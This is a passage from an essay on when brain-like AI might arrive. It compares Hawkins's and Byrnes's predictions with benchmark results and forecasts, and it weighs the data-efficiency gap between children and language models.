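In 2004 Hawkins claimed in the subtitle of *On Intelligence* that a new understanding of the brain would lead to "truly intelligent machines". Twenty-two years later, his theory has contributed little to the most capable AI systems.

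He was more specific in a 2019 podcast interview, where he said he thought the hard part was over because he had the right framework for understanding the cortex. If AI researchers took up his ideas, they should be able to build machines with human-like intelligence in less than 20 years. The prediction hasn't failed, since the deadline is 2039, and he could also say that nobody has tested it, since most AI companies have ignored his theory. But he was probably wrong that the hard part was over. He has since revised the theory, and in 2025 Monty could still recognise only single, rigid objects.

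Byrnes gives a wider range. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he writes that the next kind of AI, which he expects to be brain-like, is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) gives the same range for superintelligent brain-like AI, though he adds that it could take more or less time.

He won't rule out 2030 because AI can change a lot in five years. By his account, large language models didn't exist at the start of 2018, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. He won't rule out 2050 either, because simple ideas can take a long time to find. People took decades to put wheels on suitcases, and mathematicians still haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize.

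These are honest statements of uncertainty, but we can learn little from Byrnes's record so far, because nothing that happens before 2050 could show that his range was too early. Flourish's prediction of a breakthrough within five years is easier to check, but the company was raising money when it made that prediction.

Byrnes also expects little warning before superintelligence. He thinks most of the work lies in getting brain-like AI to do anything impressive. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of work, spread over at most about two years. If he is right, we can infer little from the weakness of today's brain-like systems about how soon they will succeed, but we also lose the most obvious way to check whether he is on the right track.

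### How capable is other AI?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long tasks take skilled people and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, at about 3.5 hours. A later correction lowered recent results by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks are mostly about software, and a model that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work.

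ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a program can work out unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported scores of 62.7% with its own standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. This is a large gain in six months. But a game is much shorter than a job or a research project, and the foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

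Forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) still differ widely. In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus gave October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), gave a median of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Part of the difference comes from the panel's definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

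The middle of Byrnes's 2026 range is 2041, although he doesn't offer it as his best guess. Brain-like AI in 2041 would arrive nine years after other AI if other AI reached general ability in 2032, or nine years before it if that took until 2050. Either way, it would arrive before Schons's optimistic date for emulation. The comparison is rough, because the forecasters' dates cover AI of every kind, including brain-like AI.

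### Would AI speed up neuroscience?

If other AI becomes very capable first, it could help researchers find the cortical algorithm. It would probably help brain emulation less, because more of that work is physical. For example, neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study how cells change. Researchers would also want to test the whole process on mice before scanning a human brain.

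Theorists can do more of their work on a computer. An AI system could read the literature, propose thousands of learning rules and test each on small tasks. Researchers would still need recordings from animals to find out whether the cortex uses a given rule, but people building AI only need a rule that works.

Suppose finding the algorithm would take 20 years, with 16 spent on thinking, programming and analysis and four on waiting for experiments. If AI made everything but the waiting ten times faster, the project would take 1.6 + 4 = 5.6 years. Suppose emulation would take 25 years, with eight spent on analysis and 17 on physical work. The same speedup would reduce this only to 0.8 + 17 = 17.8 years. These numbers aren't based on measurements, but AI will speed up the search for the algorithm more than emulation as long as the search involves proportionally less physical work.

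The same AI would also speed up ordinary AI research, which needs no mice. So AI's help makes brain-like AI more likely to arrive before emulation, but not before other AI. A reader commented under *Foom & Doom 1* that language models would presumably have to surpass human researchers before they could invent a better kind of AI. In that case, other AI would already have general ability in at least one important sense.

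Byrnes doubts that language models will get that far. He expects them to help with the search only as tools, like a search engine or a programming library. The evidence is mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from unpublished machine-learning research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the results. Two cases can't show what later models will do, and neither involved neuroscience.

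### Why Byrnes expects language models to fall short

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that the cortex has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His main example is that a group of people can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without help from any other kind of intelligence. No AI could do this in June 2025, and he expects language models never will.

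Byrnes attributes the limits of language models to how they learn. They get most of their abilities by imitating human text, which quickly brings them close to what people already know but doesn't teach them to go much further. Children can create a language without having one to imitate, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they developed a sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes expects that a language model trained on no grammatical language would never produce any.

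Language models also don't normally keep learning after their developers release them. They can use new information within a conversation, but their weights stay the same. People learn continually, so an employee's tenth month on a job builds on the first nine.

Language models are now also trained with rewards for correct answers, but Byrnes argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026) that their abilities still come mainly from imitation. A commenter thought it safer to say that models get their basic concepts from imitation and that rewards then reshape those concepts to varying degrees.

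Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, summarises Byrnes as saying that language models will plateau. In June 2026 Byrnes wrote that he regretted using that word. He now compares language models to chess programs, which improve with every version but will never take over the world. This makes his view harder to test, because models could keep setting records while lacking the abilities he has in mind. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are still some evidence against his view, since working out an unfamiliar game is a small example of what he says these models do badly. His example of the company remains a clear test, and no AI is known to have passed it.

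### A hundred million words

A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. Developers train leading open models on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which are fragments of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. That is 11 to 30 trillion words, or 110,000 to 300,000 times as many as the child has heard.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (June 2026) gives a ratio of only about 10,000, which doesn't match its own figures. But its main argument doesn't depend on the ratio. The paper argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that engineers can close much of the rest with known methods.

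One thing the word count leaves out is everything the child sees. The essay estimates this as follows:

1. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, which carry about 10 bits per second each.
2. The second eye adds perhaps 20%, because both eyes see much the same scene.
3. In 12 years a child is awake for about 200 million seconds, so the total is 10⁶ × 10 × 1.2 × 2 × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.
4. At about four bits per token, 40 trillion tokens contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

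By this estimate, the child has received 15 times as much information as the model. Byrnes replied that people born blind are just as intelligent as everyone else. He believed, without having double-checked, that more than 99% of sensory data is visual. If so, a blind child receives at most about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, a seventh of what the model gets. The essay's guess is instead that the other senses together carry about as much as vision, in which case the blind child still receives far more than the model. Either way, blind people lose at least half of the data with little harm to their intelligence, so the quantity of sensory data probably isn't what makes people learn so well.

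### Experience, size and imagination

The essay also points out that people rarely start a task from nothing. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after nearly two decades of learning about objects, space and other people. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise its objects. Players took more than 20 minutes to finish this version, compared with under two minutes for the original.

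Byrnes accepts this point about driving, but says that current AI would lose a fair comparison too. No existing program could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He thinks that if one could, a company would have used it, because this would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The essayist gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing program could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person. The enlarged program would need over 1,000 times the memory of a Tesla's computer. Two years is still far more than 30 hours, and the essayist agreed that some algorithmic ideas are missing.

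Another proposed explanation is the brain's size. The brain has about 15 times as many synapses as Claude Mythos is rumoured to have weights (about 10 trillion). Larger models need less data to reach the same error. The essay cites a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and Besiroglu and colleagues corrected in 2024:

error = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2085/*D*^0.366

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. If we treat a synapse as a weight, we can use the formula to see how much the brain's size would help. For a model with 10 trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the second term is about 0.015 and the third about 0.032. Making the model 15 times larger lowers the second term by about 0.009, so the third can rise by that much without increasing the error. That allows the developer to use about half as much data. A factor of two explains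 almost none of a gap of more than 100,000.

The formula comes from much smaller models trained on each text about once, so it may not hold for anything like a brain. A synapse may also do more than a weight. Size is a better explanation in the case of self-driving cars, whose onboard computers can hold only a few tens of billions of weights.

The essay's most promising explanation is that people practise in their heads. Dreamer 4, a 2025 program, learned from 2,500 hours of recorded play to predict what would happen in the video game *Minecraft*. It then practised inside its own predictions and learned to find diamonds, a task that takes thousands of steps, without playing the real game during training. Another program, EfficientZero V2, outscored people on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each, but did very badly on some games that required long exploration.

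Byrnes thinks such comparisons should count imagined practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, played 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had imagined the rest, he would still consider the 40 million important. He adds that people usually stop paying attention to their surroundings while replaying a memory, so imagined practice partly replaces real experience instead of adding to it.

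Dreamer 4 and similar programs need less data because they use more computation. The essay therefore concludes that training an AGI would take at least 1,000 times the computing power of a gaming graphics card, while Byrnes thinks one such card might be enough. But his estimate is based mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, so he could be right about computing power even if he is wrong about data.

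### What if the gap is real?

If known methods can close the gap, AI companies have the money and computers to do it without studying the brain, and brain-like AI will probably come after other AI. If they can't, an algorithm taken from the cortex might close it, but we can't tell from the gap when anyone will find one. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Byrnes that current methods lack something fundamental, and concludes that AGI isn't close. The reader who commented under *Foom & Doom 1* saw no reason to expect a much better kind of AI within five or ten years if language models fail, since neuroscientists have searched for so long without success.

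A working prototype could change this quickly. A commenter on the June 2026 essay pointed out that training with automatically checked answers spread to every leading model during 2025. Companies could adopt a cortical learning rule just as fast, and might add it to a language model instead of starting from scratch.

A critic of *Foom & Doom 1* thinks the first versions of a brain-like algorithm would be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, and that companies would combine them with language models and run them in large data centres. In his view, such a system could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes had already argued that a slow transition needs some bottleneck that takes years to remove, and that he can't see what it would be. The critic answers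 that the bottleneck is making the algorithm efficient.

A hybrid would also make it harder to say which kind of AI came first. Engineers are already trying to build systems that learn continually and plan with a model of the world, which is roughly what Byrnes thinks the brain does. He counts AI as brain-like even if engineers reinvent the brain's methods on their own, so an AI company could build it without learning anything from neuroscience.
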